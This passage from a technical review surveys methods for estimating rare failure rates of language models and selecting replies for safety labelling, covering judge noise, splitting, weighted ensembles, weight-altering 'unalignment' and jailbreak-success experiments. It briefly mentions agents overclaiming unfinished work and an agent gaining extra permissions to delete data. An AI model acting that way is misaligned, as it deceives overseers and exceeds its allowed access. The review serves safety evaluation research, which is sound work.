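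which gives 4.4 and 3.6. Girrbach and colleagues found that such averages usually matched or beat ordinary grades at picking the better of two replies. They also tried the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether a reply is good, and found that most values were close to 0 or 1.

That bunching isn't in itself a problem for splitting, because the walk uses only the order of the scores. Scores of 0.0001 and 0.0002 are as useful as 0.1 and 0.2 if the difference between them reflects a real difference between the outputs. For the same reason, poor calibration does no direct harm. Hu (2026) found in *Safety-Flag* that all six general-purpose models in a moderation test were overconfident. Rescaling each model's log-odds by a single fitted number cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but left the order unchanged, so a walk would run as before.

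The order of the scores can suffer too. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a safety classifier that could either answer at once or reason first. Reasoning pushed most scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of safe texts, the classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. This detection rate depends only on the order of the scores and on ties, so a change in spacing can't explain the drop. Reasoning had put many safe texts among the highest scores.

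Confidence that a model states in words is coarser still. Hu found that confidence stated on a scale of 1 to 10 was better calibrated than token probabilities, but it can take only ten values. Stated confidence could not catch any unsafe texts at the 1% limit on several of the datasets that Chegini and colleagues used. One likely reason is that more than 1% of safe texts shared the top score. Developers who use OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5.4-mini have no alternative, because OpenAI's interface hides the model's token probabilities.

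### A fine score may measure the wrong thing

A classifier's probability of "unsafe" measures its confidence, which may have little to do with how close a text is to breaking the policy. *BingoGuard* (2025) compared this probability with the severity of harmful texts and found only a weak correlation. For two of the three classifiers tested, the average probability was above 0.9 at every level of severity. Ranking replies to the same request by probability gave a different order from ranking them by severity for 20% to 29% of the 279 requests, depending on the classifier.

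These comparisons covered only texts that were already unsafe. A walk spends nearly all its time among safe texts, and their order matters more. Training a classifier only on the labels "safe" and "unsafe" doesn't directly teach it to rank one safe text above another. Strong classifiers can also be confident when they are wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guardrails it tested but gave less reliable confidence estimates, and Qwen3Guard made more mistakes with over 90% confidence.

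*ProbGuard* (2026) uses a score better suited to splitting, the predicted probability that the rest of an unfinished reply will turn unsafe. To get training targets, the model continues each reply many times and the unsafe endings are counted. Using these counts directly as scores would again leave many replies tied at zero. With 100 continuations and a true risk of 1 in 10,000, the count would be zero 99% of the time. A trained predictor can interpolate between these counts, though at very low risks it has few positive examples to learn from.

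### When the same case gets different scores

Splitting also assumes that a case has one fixed score. Many judges give different answers when they grade the same text twice, even with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on the same pairs of replies at temperature zero. Verdicts flipped at rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable combination of judge and test. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of about 5% overall, but about 40% on the pairs where its verdict changed at least once.

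Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found a higher average of 13.6% over 50 repetitions, but deliberately chose replies of similar quality and used the default temperature. Verdicts varied less in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 774 agent runs eight times each to see whether agents admitted leaving work unfinished. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict differed from the majority only about 2.3% of the time. Hu also found that moderation verdicts hardly changed when repeated if each model always gave its most likely answer.

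Small changes in the judge's instructions can matter more than repetition. In Yagubyan's tests, an equivalent rewording of the prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded safety policies without changing their meaning and found that the judges changed their verdicts on largely different items. Combining several judges could therefore remove some of these changes, although the judges agreed on only 63% to 88% of the original items.

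Noise is especially harmful to a walk that only goes up, because it keeps every score that is too high by luck. The judge in the earlier example wrongly fails one safe output in 1,000, so it reports ten false failures for every real one when p = 1/10,000. If its errors are random and the score is otherwise continuous, the walk would reach a failing verdict in 6.8 moves on average instead of the usual 9.2, so it would look more efficient even though most of the failures it found would be false.

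Repeating the judgement before accepting a case helps if the errors are independent. In this example, requiring two failing verdicts would reduce false failures to about 1% of the finds. Yagubyan needed 11 votes for the majority to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time. Using 11 votes for every evaluation in a walk with a continuous score would raise the number of judge calls per failure from 185 to about 2,000, still well below the 10,000 outputs needed with random drawing.

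But errors that cluster on particular texts are harder to remove by majority vote. When a judge is almost equally likely to vote either way on a text, the majority of 11 votes still depends partly on chance, and a method that searches for the boundary will select many such texts.

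## When the input is text and not a vector of numbers

Ties and noise can affect any score, including one from a bridge simulation, but text adds a separate difficulty. An engineer's input might be a list of eight numbers, so "a slightly different case" and "the distance between two cases" have obvious meanings. Their meanings are less obvious for a language model's reply, which is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that may be three tokens long or three thousand.

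### Which parts of the method need a vector

The log(1/p) law holds even when the inputs are text, such as emails, because Walter's proof uses only the rank of each new score among the cases that beat the previous one. Other parts of the method need more than these ranks.

| Part of the method | What it requires | Does it work for text? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of log(1/p) moves | A score and random draws from above it | Yes |
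| Correction for ties | The same | Yes |
| d + 1 opening evaluations | A fixed number d of input variables | No, because length varies |
| Small random changes by adding normal noise | Inputs with a known continuous distribution | No, because half a token has no meaning |
| Gaussian process surrogate | A distance that predicts differences in score | Only through an embedding |
| First design on a large sphere | A centre, with extreme inputs far from it | No |

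An embedding, the fixed-length list of numbers a model uses to represent a text, solves part of the problem by giving every text the same number of variables and a distance to every other text. But embeddings can run to thousands of numbers, and Walter's first design needs at least one opening evaluation for each number. Also, although a model can compute the embedding of any text, a list of numbers chosen by adding noise may not correspond to any text.

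Text can formally be represented as a vector of numbers. The software picks each token with a random number, so 100 random numbers determine a reply of 100 tokens, and an engineer could add noise to those numbers. But if the noise changes the second token, every later token has a different context. Two nearby lists of random numbers can therefore produce unrelated replies with unrelated scores, so a walk through such lists would do little better than random drawing.

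A more suitable small change is to keep the start of a reply and have the model rewrite the rest. If replies have a fixed length and the cut is placed at random, repeated rewriting preserves the model's distribution, as Walter's noise step preserves a normal one. Rejecting every rewrite that doesn't beat the current score would then give the conditional draws that his walk needs. With 20 attempts per move and p = 1/10,000, this would again take about 185 scored replies per failure.

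That budget assumes 20 attempts are enough to get away from the starting text, which is doubtful. A cut near the start produces an almost entirely new reply, which will rarely beat a high score, so late in a walk most successful cuts fall near the end. The opening then hardly changes, and the walk can't reach failures that begin differently.

### Markov chains over tokens

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a Markov chain that changes the prompt instead of the reply. Their prompts were strings of random tokens, such as fragments of Python code, and a "failure" was a small model choosing one particular token as its next output. At each step, the chain picks a position in the prompt and proposes a replacement token that should raise the model's raw score for the target. It accepts or rejects the replacement so that, in the long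 run, it visits each prompt x in proportion to

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\!\big(M_t(x)/T\big),$$

where p(x) is the prompt's original probability, $M_t(x)$ is the raw score for the target token and T sets how strongly the chain favours high scores. Weighting the results then corrects for the bias towards failures.

The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton gave each method 65,536 model calls, too few for random sampling to find most targets even once. They checked the estimates against 4.3 billion random prompts. The Markov chain did best on the largest of their three models, while a simpler search that treats every token as independent did better on the smaller ones.

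Both searches work by finding real prompts that cause the failure, so Wu and Hilton compare them to red teaming. They also tried methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations without finding such a prompt. These methods were less accurate in the tests, but they could still work where searching is infeasible. For example, if a model applied a cryptographic hash to its input, nobody could find the input behind a given output, but the probability of that output would be easy to calculate.

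The experiment avoided two of the main problems in safety work. Every prompt had a continuous score, because the model assigns a number to the target token even when it outputs another. A harmful reply has no single token whose score measures how close the model came to writing it. The tokens in each prompt were also independent, so the prompt's probability was easy to calculate, but the prompts bore little resemblance to ordinary requests. Even in this setting, Parulekar and Liu found that such searches often find no prompt that produces the rarest targets and return an estimate of zero.

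In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) applied the cut-and-rewrite step described above to whole replies. They estimated how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, produces text that is hard to read. They scored the text with the automated readability index, which rises with average word and sentence length. They biased the sampling towards high scores, strengthening the bias in ten stages instead of raising a threshold, then combined the samples from all stages into one estimate.

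The chain produced about 8 million story endings with roughly as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary ones, because each rewrite generates only about half an ending. It reached readability scores well beyond those in the random sample and estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller. The smallest estimates were still rough, and doubling the number of steps changed some of them by almost 100%.

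The endings are real text from the original model, so a developer could label them and train on them. Many of the highest-scoring endings failed in an unexpected way. One described a friend named "Trurururu" and then repeated "ru" more than 50 times. No child could read that, but the story isn't advanced prose either. The index gives higher scores to long words, and repeating a syllable was the easiest way for the chain to produce one. Dorman and colleagues suggest that counting repeated tokens, which takes little compute, could give early warning of such text.

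This would be harder for harmful content, for two reasons. First, a computer can calculate the readability index almost instantly, while a judge model would have to score all 8 million endings. Second, the index gives every story a graded score, but most outputs contain no harmful content. Dorman and colleagues note that in such cases the method needs a smoother substitute that rises before the property appears.

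The chain also has trouble reaching isolated failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested it on events whose probabilities they had verified, and it found none of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to its reliance on local changes, which makes it hard to reach failures unlike the current text. They were comparing the chain with their own method, but their explanation fits the way openings become fixed in a cut-and-rewrite walk.

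### Splitting replies while the model writes them

A language model writes from left to right, so a developer can also apply splitting to unfinished replies. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted a method that physicists have used since 1996 to simulate how proteins meet:

1. Start many replies to the same prompt and give each an equal weight.
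2. Pause at a checkpoint and group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in failure.
3. Copy replies in small groups and drop replies in large ones until every group has about the same number. Share each group's total weight equally among its members.
4. Let the original model continue every reply, and repeat steps 2 and 3 at each checkpoint.
5. Estimate p by adding up the weights of the finished replies that fail.

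Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished replies look suspicious. After copying and dropping, there are 500 suspicious replies with a weight of 0.00002 each and 500 harmless-looking ones with a weight of 0.00198 each. If 50 of the suspicious replies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001. Ordinary sampling would produce about one failure from the same 1,000 replies.

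The estimate is right on average however the developer groups the replies, because copying and dropping replies never change a group's total weight. Poor grouping only makes the estimate vary more. The developer would ideally group replies by their true probability of ending in failure, which ProbGuard was trained to predict. Liu and colleagues avoided extra training by grouping replies with similar activations inside the model early in a reply, when there is little text to judge, and switching to a judge's score later.

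The first test was on a toxic ending to a children's story, which had a probability of about 1 in 81,000. Each run had a budget of 14,336 samples, and ordinary sampling with that many would find no toxic ending 84% of the time.

| Way of grouping | Finished stories that were toxic | Error of the average estimate | Efficiency in estimating p, compared with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.1% | 72.8% | 0.18 times |
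| Judge's score throughout | 97.3% | 49.7% | 0.38 times |
| Activations first, then score | 76.7% | 4.2% | 2.16 times |

The errors in the third column are uncertain because the reference probability comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million random ones, which gives it a standard error of about 28%. The last column reflects how much single runs varied. Even with the best grouping shown, the standard deviation between runs was about 1.6 times the average estimate.

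The second column matters more to a developer who wants training examples. Scoring alone produced the highest share of toxic stories, but it estimated p less accurately than random sampling did. The share of toxic stories doesn't show how many different failures the developer would get, because copies of a reply are identical up to the checkpoint. In the example above, the 50 failures come from at most ten openings.

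The method helped much less on a larger model. Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B requests from several harmful categories, with a budget of 1,024 samples. For a request about illegal goods, 0.61% of the method's finished replies were failures, compared with 0.25% in random sampling. For hate and harassment, the share was 2.33%, below the 3.79% from random sampling. The method's estimates of p were closer to the reference than those from competing methods, but a developer looking for failures would have gained little or nothing. These failures were fairly common, so the test doesn't show how the method would perform at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

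All the replies come from the original model, which helps when a safety policy changes. In another test on children's stories, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity after sampling, which raised p from about 4 in 100,000 to 29 in 100,000. With activation-based groups, estimates that reused the old samples had errors of 1% to 2%. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original definition, including the one by Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60% too low because they had rarely sampled the newly included stories.

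### Splitting among activations

Another option is to replace text with something that really is a vector. Parulekar and Liu work with the activations just before the model chooses its next token, where each input has a list of numbers of fixed length. They fit a probability distribution to activations from ordinary inputs, then run splitting on points from that distribution. The score measures how close the target token is to being the model's choice. Each small change adds normal noise and a push towards more typical activations,

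$$x' = x + h\,\nabla \log \pi(x) + \sqrt{2h}\;\xi,$$

where π is the fitted distribution, limited to points above the current level, h is the step size and ξ is random normal noise. An acceptance test then corrects for the finite step size.

Activations have almost everything that text lacks: a fixed number of variables, a meaningful small change and a continuous score. The weakness is that splitting estimates the probability of failure under a fitted distribution, which may differ from the true distribution of activations. The two are most likely to differ on atypical inputs, where there is little data to fit and where the rare failures are.

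A point that is plausible under the fitted distribution may also correspond to no text, so a developer has nothing to label. Such points might help train a probe like the one in Anthropic's classifier, but only if real inputs can produce similar activations.

The tests used the same small models and single-token failures as Wu and Hilton. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat the best existing one on two of three models and nearly matched it on the third. When underestimates counted far more, an older extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer that bias.

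### Sampling from an altered model

Angell and colleagues do importance sampling by altering the model's activations. Yang and colleagues report that this reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 at probabilities around 1 in 10,000. But they point out that the method needs examples of failure to determine how to alter the model, and finding those is the original problem.

Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, changes the model's weights and needs no examples of failure. It separates the definition of failure, which can be a plain yes or no, from the signal that guides the search. This suits text because a pass-or-fail judge gives no intermediate scores. The ideal intermediate score for an unfinished reply is its probability of ending in failure, but calculating that exactly requires summing over every possible continuation. GPT-2 Small's vocabulary allows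 about 10⁴⁷ sequences of only ten tokens.

The guiding signal can be much cruder. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command, even though some deletions are harmless. Including harmless cases only wastes samples, but leaving out a type of failure is worse because the altered model may almost never produce it.

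The alteration also has to make all failures more likely by a similar factor. Otherwise most estimates are too low, and the occasional failure of a neglected kind gets an enormous weight. Yang and colleagues add a penalty for concentrating on a few easy failures, but they acknowledge that it can't recover failures the guiding signal misses. The clustering in Walter's watermark test had a similar cause.

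The tests covered more than 300 events on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the evidence for very rare events comes from a test of whether particular tokens appear in the output. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, counting the computation needed to alter the model. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 128 samples per estimate gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. A guiding signal is easy to build for a token because the model already assigns it a probability. It is harder to build for harmful advice, which can take many forms, because a signal that covered all of them would be close to a finished safety classifier.

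### A learned distance to failure

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the missing score with a distance in embedding space and runs ordinary subset simulation on that distance. If this worked without labelled failures, a developer could use it to choose a first design for text.

Their language-model experiment estimates how often jailbreaks succeed when a small share of users are attackers. An attacking model made up to 20 attempts at each of 2,016 requests, about half of them harmful, while Llama-3.1-8B replied. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the 40,320 replies, and a reply counted as a failure if its predicted probability of being unsafe exceeded 0.80. The method then has four parts:

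1. **Embedding.** Pass each reply through Llama Guard, average the activations in its last layer to get 4,096 numbers, and compress these to 64.
2. **Ruler.** Choose a formula that turns the 64 numbers into a single score, higher for replies that look more like known failures.
3. **Levels.** Run subset simulation on this score until the threshold reaches a final value τ.
4. **Correction.** Use labelled replies to convert the share of cases above τ into the share that are failures.

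The best ruler was also one of the simplest. It finds the direction $v_1$ in which the embeddings vary most and measures how far along it each reply lies:

$$G(z) = (z - \bar z)^{\mathsf T} v_1,$$

where z is the reply's embedding and $\bar z$ is the average embedding. The researchers set τ at the 75th percentile of the failures' scores, so only about a quarter of known failures lie above it. The correction makes up for the rest:

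$$P(\text{failure}) = P(G \ge \tau)\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of replies above τ that are failures, and recall is the share of all failures that are above τ. If precision is 90% and recall is 25%, the estimate is 3.6 times the share of replies above τ.

#### How accurate is it?

The estimates differed from the reference probabilities by an average of 2.6%, but the confidence intervals for the reference probabilities extended an average of 27.9% to either side. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the result as agreement within the uncertainty of the reference. The true error could be many times larger than 2.6%.

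The close agreement is also less surprising than it seems, because the correction formula is an identity. If precision and recall come from the same records as the reference failure rate, the formula must return that rate whenever the simulation correctly measures the share of embeddings above τ. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of replies for the correction, so the 2.6% may mainly show that subset simulation can measure that share.

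Between 5% and 25% of attacks succeeded. Failures were rare overall only because the researchers multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers, which ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. Anyone who accepts that assumption can label 1,000 random attacks, estimate a 10% success rate to within about one percentage point, and multiply it by the same share. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can find or measure failures that are rare even among attacks.

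In a more informative test, on a different style of attack, the old correction gave an estimate about 42% too low. After the researchers recalculated precision and recall on the new attacks, the error fell to 2.93%. The score and its threshold could be reused, but converting the score to a probability required labelled failures from the new attacks.

The paper also proves that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the probability it is meant to measure. This guarantee does not protect against underestimating a danger, because a method that always returned zero would satisfy it.

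#### Most rulers failed

The results varied enormously with the choice of ruler.

| Ruler | Average error on jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Direction of greatest variation | 2.6% |
| Line from the average safe reply to the average failure | 2.8% |
| Fisher's linear discriminant | 17% |
| Distance from the failures, adjusted for their spread | 57% |
| Logistic regression trained on the labels | 115% |
| Safe-to-failure line rotated by 90° | 3,996% |

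The rotated line in the last row had worked best in an earlier experiment on images of handwritten digits, where the adjusted distance had also done well. On text, the adjusted distance failed because 56 of the 64 numbers in the compressed embedding were mostly noise, which the adjustment magnified. A developer therefore can't assume that closeness in an embedding means closeness to failure, or that a distance that works for one kind of data will work for another.

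Logistic regression did badly even though, by one standard measure, it separated jailbreaks from other replies better than any other ruler. The cause is the same as for a classifier trained on 40% failures. If a share η of users are attackers, safe replies above the threshold inflate the estimate by a proportion of

$$\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\times\frac{\text{share of ordinary users' replies above }\tau}{\text{share of attackers' replies above }\tau}.$$

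When one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the first factor is 999. If the attackers' replies are 1,000 times as likely to lie above the threshold as ordinary users' replies, the estimate is still about twice what it should be.

Wang and colleagues propose choosing a ruler in advance by comparing the scores of safe replies with those of failures. Their method ranked the best ruler first, but they compared only six types, and the confidence interval for the method's correlation with accuracy runs from 0 to 1. The method also requires labelled failures.

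#### The circularity for a first design

SCARCE uses labelled failures to decide which end of the ruler is dangerous, set τ, calculate the correction and choose among rulers. They were easy to collect in the experiment because so many attacks succeeded. When failures are rare, a developer choosing a first design has few or none, and one who already had enough for these steps would no longer need a first design.

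Finding failures doesn't require all of these uses. A walk depends only on the order of the scores, so it could omit τ and the correction. The best-performing ruler's direction comes from unlabeled data, and a few known failures might be enough to show which end of it corresponds to failure. A developer could then move along the ruler toward that end and have an expert check the replies there.

Even this version relies on a collection with many failures. About half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, and an attacking model had worked on them for up to 20 turns, so harmfulness may well have been the largest difference between the replies. In a random sample of ordinary traffic, the largest difference might be the language or the subject. Llama Guard, which was trained to recognise unsafe text, also supplied both the embeddings and the labels for which replies were failures. A measure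 based on these embeddings can therefore inherit Llama Guard's errors in recognising unsafe text, and comparing the measure with Llama Guard's verdicts won't reveal them.

SCARCE also leaves open how to produce new replies. Its general procedure calls for a Markov chain that stays above the current level, but the language-model experiment uses embeddings of replies that Llama Guard has already judged. The experiment therefore produces a probability but no new text for an expert to label.

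### Which methods produce text to label

| Method | What it changes | What it needs first | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton's chain | One token of a prompt | A raw score for the target token | Failing prompts made of random tokens |
| Dorman and colleagues' chain | The end of a reply | A graded score | Failing replies from the original model |
| Weighted ensemble | The number of copies of an unfinished reply | A useful way to group replies | Failing replies, many with the same opening |
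| Splitting among activations | A list of activations | A fitted distribution of activations | A probability |
| Angell and colleagues' altered activations | The model's activations | Examples of failure | Failing replies from the altered model |
| Iterative unalignment | The model's weights | A signal that covers every kind of failure | Failing replies from the altered model |
| SCARCE | Which embeddings lie above the current level | Labelled failures | A probability |

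Replies from an altered model can be used as training examples, but some may be replies the original model would almost never write. A developer with a limited labelling budget could sample replies in proportion to their importance weights, so that the expert's time goes to failures users are more likely to see.

All of these methods rely on a judge or another automatic rule to recognise failures. Most apply it many thousands of times, so some of the failures they report will be false alarms.

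### How engineers handle long vectors

Engineers have also begun to use learned embeddings, because Gaussian processes struggle when the input has dozens of variables. In *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, Gao and Karniadakis (2026) use a neural network as the surrogate for problems with up to 100 inputs. An encoder compresses the inputs to ten numbers, and the rest of the network predicts the score from them.

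Their method gradually shifts the distribution from which it draws cases towards the failure region. In each round, it draws 10,000 candidates and picks 70 to simulate, one at a time, by the highest value of

$$S(x) = -\,|\hat g(x)| + \beta\, d(x).$$

Here $|\hat g(x)|$ is the predicted distance from the failure threshold, and d(x) is the distance, measured in the ten compressed numbers, to the nearest case already simulated or picked. Both are rescaled from 0 to 1, and β sets the balance between them. An ordinary neural network doesn't provide the standard deviation that a Gaussian process does, so the rule uses d(x) instead to favor cases unlike those already tested.

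The clearest published comparison uses a problem with two inputs, four separate failure regions and a failure probability of about 1 in 830,000. The surrogate method took about 190 simulations and had an error of 2.4%. When the researchers picked cases at random instead of by the formula, 210 simulations gave an error of 38.7%. The same shifting distribution without a surrogate took about 11,000 simulations and had an error of 0.8%.

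The figure of 190 is an average that divides the opening simulations among 50 repetitions. A single run would take about 220. Sharing the opening simulations lowers the average more in the problems with many inputs, where the opening set has 512 simulations. The two-input test used a plain network without the encoder, so it supports the rule for picking cases but not the compression. For the larger problems, Gao and Karniadakis report similar accuracy with substantially fewer simulations than the version without a surrogate.

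Their inputs are still lists of fixed length with a known distribution, so the method as a whole doesn't apply to text, but the way it uses the compressed numbers would. It draws real cases first, then uses the compressed numbers to predict scores and avoid near-duplicates, never to create a case. A developer could do the same with text by having the original model write the replies, through cut-and-rewrite chains or weighted ensembles, and using embeddings only to choose which replies an expert should label. The expert wouldn't have to label 50 versions of the same opening, and it wouldn't matter that most points in embedding space correspond to no text.

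## Whether a label near the boundary is worth more than one elsewhere

Most of the comparisons so far concern how much effort it takes to find a failure. A developer also needs to know how much a classifier learns from each label. In theory, a classifier can learn as much from one label near the boundary as from many elsewhere, but this advantage shrinks when failures are rare or the boundary is complicated. It shrinks further when people disagree about the cases next to the boundary.

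Labeling near the boundary helps most when cases lie on a line and a single threshold separates safe from failing. If a developer labels n cases at random, the labeled cases divide the line into pieces that each hold about 1/n of all cases. The threshold could be anywhere inside one of those pieces, so getting the error rate below ε takes about 1/ε labels. The halving search described earlier needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that means about 10 labels instead of 1,000.

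### When one side of the boundary is rare

*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) gives an example in which this gain disappears. The cases lie around a circle, and a straight line cuts off a small arc of failures. Suppose the arc holds a share ε of all cases and could be any of 1/ε separate arcs. A safe label rules out only the arc it came from, so any strategy has to check about half the arcs for an even chance of finding the right one. The developer can't begin halving until they have one safe case and one failure.

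Once someone finds a failure, the search becomes easy again. In the earlier example of a million texts in a line with 100 adjacent failures, finding the first failure takes about 10,000 of the 10,040 labels.

Labelling near the boundary still has some advantage over random labelling if the developer wants an accurate boundary. A classifier that flags nothing has an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 here, so a useful target has to be much lower. To reduce the errors to 1% of the number of failures, random labelling needs about a million labels, while random search followed by halving needs 10,040. That is 100 times fewer labels, compared with about 50,000 times fewer at the same error rate if the threshold were in the middle of the line.

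Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman (2008), in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, object that such examples make active learning look worse than it is. They distinguish finding a good classifier from proving that it is good. If there are no failures, a classifier that flags nothing is perfect from the start, but confirming that its error is below ε takes about 1/ε labels. They prove that, for a broad range of problems, active learning eventually needs far fewer labels than random labelling to find a good classifier. The proof holds the failure rate fixed while the required accuracy increases, so the 10,000 labels needed to find the first failure become a negligible share of what random labelling would need, but the developer still has to collect them.

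Dasgupta also describes a way to avoid this problem. He adds a few unusual cases to the pool, chosen so that the same boundary divides them in half. Halving the unusual cases locates the boundary among them, which shows where to find a failure among the ordinary ones. The engineers' large sphere of extreme inputs works similarly, and red-team prompts might too. But this works only if the same boundary applies to both kinds of case, and a classifier that learns to recognise jailbreaks may learn little about harmful replies to ordinary requests.

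### How dimension and noise affect the gain

Real cases differ in more than one way, so the boundary is a surface instead of a point. Castro and Nowak (2007), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, calculated how quickly the error can fall on the hardest problems of a given type. Their result depends on three numbers:

- **Dimension, d:** the number of input variables.
- **Smoothness, α:** how gradually the boundary changes direction. At α = 1 it can have sharp corners, and higher values mean a smoother surface.
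- **Noise, κ:** how unreliable labels become near the boundary. At κ = 1, one answer remains clearly more likely than the other right up to the boundary. At κ = 2, the chance of an "unsafe" label rises steadily through 50% as a case crosses it.

With ρ = (d − 1)/α and n labels, the error beyond that of the best possible classifier falls roughly as

$$\text{active: } n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa+\rho-2)}, \qquad \text{random: } n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa+\rho-1)}.$$

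For noise-free labels, these simplify to $n^{-1/\rho}$ and $n^{-1/(\rho+1)}$. The table uses α = 1 and leaves out constant factors, so the percentages are useful only for comparing the two methods.

| Problem | Active rate | Random rate | Error left after 10,000 active labels | Error left after 10,000 random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, no noise | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.01% | 1% |
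| 2 inputs, κ = 2 | $n^{-2/3}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.22% | 1% |
| 20 inputs, no noise | $n^{-1/19}$ | $n^{-1/20}$ | 62% | 63% |

With 20 input variables, choosing which points to label makes almost no difference to the error. The procedure that Castro and Nowak analyse illustrates why. It lays a grid of parallel lines across the input space, each running along one variable, finds the threshold on each line with a version of binary search, and joins the thresholds into a surface. With ten grid positions along each of the other variables, it needs 10 lines for two variables and 10¹⁹ for twenty.

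Without noise, cutting the error to a tenth takes a tenth as many actively chosen labels as randomly chosen ones, whatever the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, however, that means 10¹⁹ labels instead of 10²⁰, which is still too many to collect.

Noise reduces the proportion of labels that active learning saves. To reach an error of ε, random labelling needs about $\varepsilon^{-1/\kappa}$ times as many labels as active learning. At an error of 1%, this factor is 100 without noise and 10 at κ = 2. It approaches 1 as κ grows but never reaches it. Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, prove that under a similar noise model, active learning always needs fewer labels in the long run for a broad range of classifiers.

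### What the theorem leaves out

These rates describe the hardest boundary of a given smoothness, and a safety classifier may face an easier one. Pretrained models' embeddings already separate texts by many meanings, so the boundary in an embedding could be nearly flat. Dasgupta cites results for a flat boundary through the centre of evenly spread cases, where active learning needs about d log(d/ε) labels and random labelling needs about d/ε. With d = 20 inputs and an error ε of 1 in 1,000, active learning needs roughly 200 labels and random labelling 20,000, again ignoring constants. But a boundary through the centre makes half of all cases failures. If a flat boundary cuts off only a small corner, the first failure is again hard to find.

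Castro and Nowak also assume that each line in their grid crosses the boundary once, with safe cases on one side and failures on the other. This assumption always gives their procedure a rough location to search, and it rules out a failure domain made up of separate regions. The procedure also requires the smoothness and noise to be known in advance, a requirement that *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) later removed.

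### Raters disagree most where the labels should help most

Human labels are less consistent than simulation results, but halving can tolerate a limited error rate if each label is used to update the probabilities of where the threshold lies, rather than to rule out half the line. If raters are right at least 75% of the time even beside the boundary, a method that Castro and Nowak describe guarantees an error of 1 in 1,000 after about 230 labels. That is many more than the 10 needed when every label is correct, but still fewer than 1,000.

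Labelling near the boundary is less worthwhile if agreement between raters falls towards 50% there, as it does at κ = 2. If 90% of raters would give a text the same label, three votes are enough to identify the majority view with 95% confidence. If only 60% would, it takes about 65 votes, which is enough to settle more than 20 of the clearer texts.

Krause and Chang recommend a kappa of 0.8 for expert labels. If both experts mark 40% of ads as unsafe, this means that they agree on about 90% of all ads. The recommendation is a rule of thumb from experience. They don't report an experiment that varied label quality, and their larger model still improved on the task where the experts' kappa fell just short of 0.8.

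Most safety labels don't reach that level. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot, and kept the ratings from 104 of those people. The majority disagreed with Google's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%.

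With 104 votes per conversation, chance can explain little of this gap. More votes would measure the crowd's opinion more precisely, but the policy's boundary is where an expert would put it. Aroyo and colleagues say they can't yet fully separate sincere differences of opinion from careless rating or badly designed questions. This matters because averaging removes careless mistakes but not a shared reading of the rules that differs from the experts'.

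*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared an automated judge with one human rater, and the two disagreed mostly about "safe help", the category between compliance and refusal. The judge agreed with the rater on 35 of the 38 replies the rater classed as compliance and 18 of the 21 classed as refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 classed as safe help. With only one rater, the study can't show whether the judge or the rater was the unusual one.

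Detailed rules can help annotators agree. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators decided whether a reply showed one specific violation from a written list, and pairs of annotators reached a kappa of 0.76 over 90 comparisons. Language models can be more consistent than people when both follow the same detailed policy. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three models reached a unanimous verdict more often than three human annotators in all three categories of harm tested.

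However, models don't always agree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the models it tested disagreed on 10% to 20% of the examples in a public safety dataset. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), pairs of automated safety judges had kappas between 0.47 and 0.66. Even when models agree, they may be making the same mistake.
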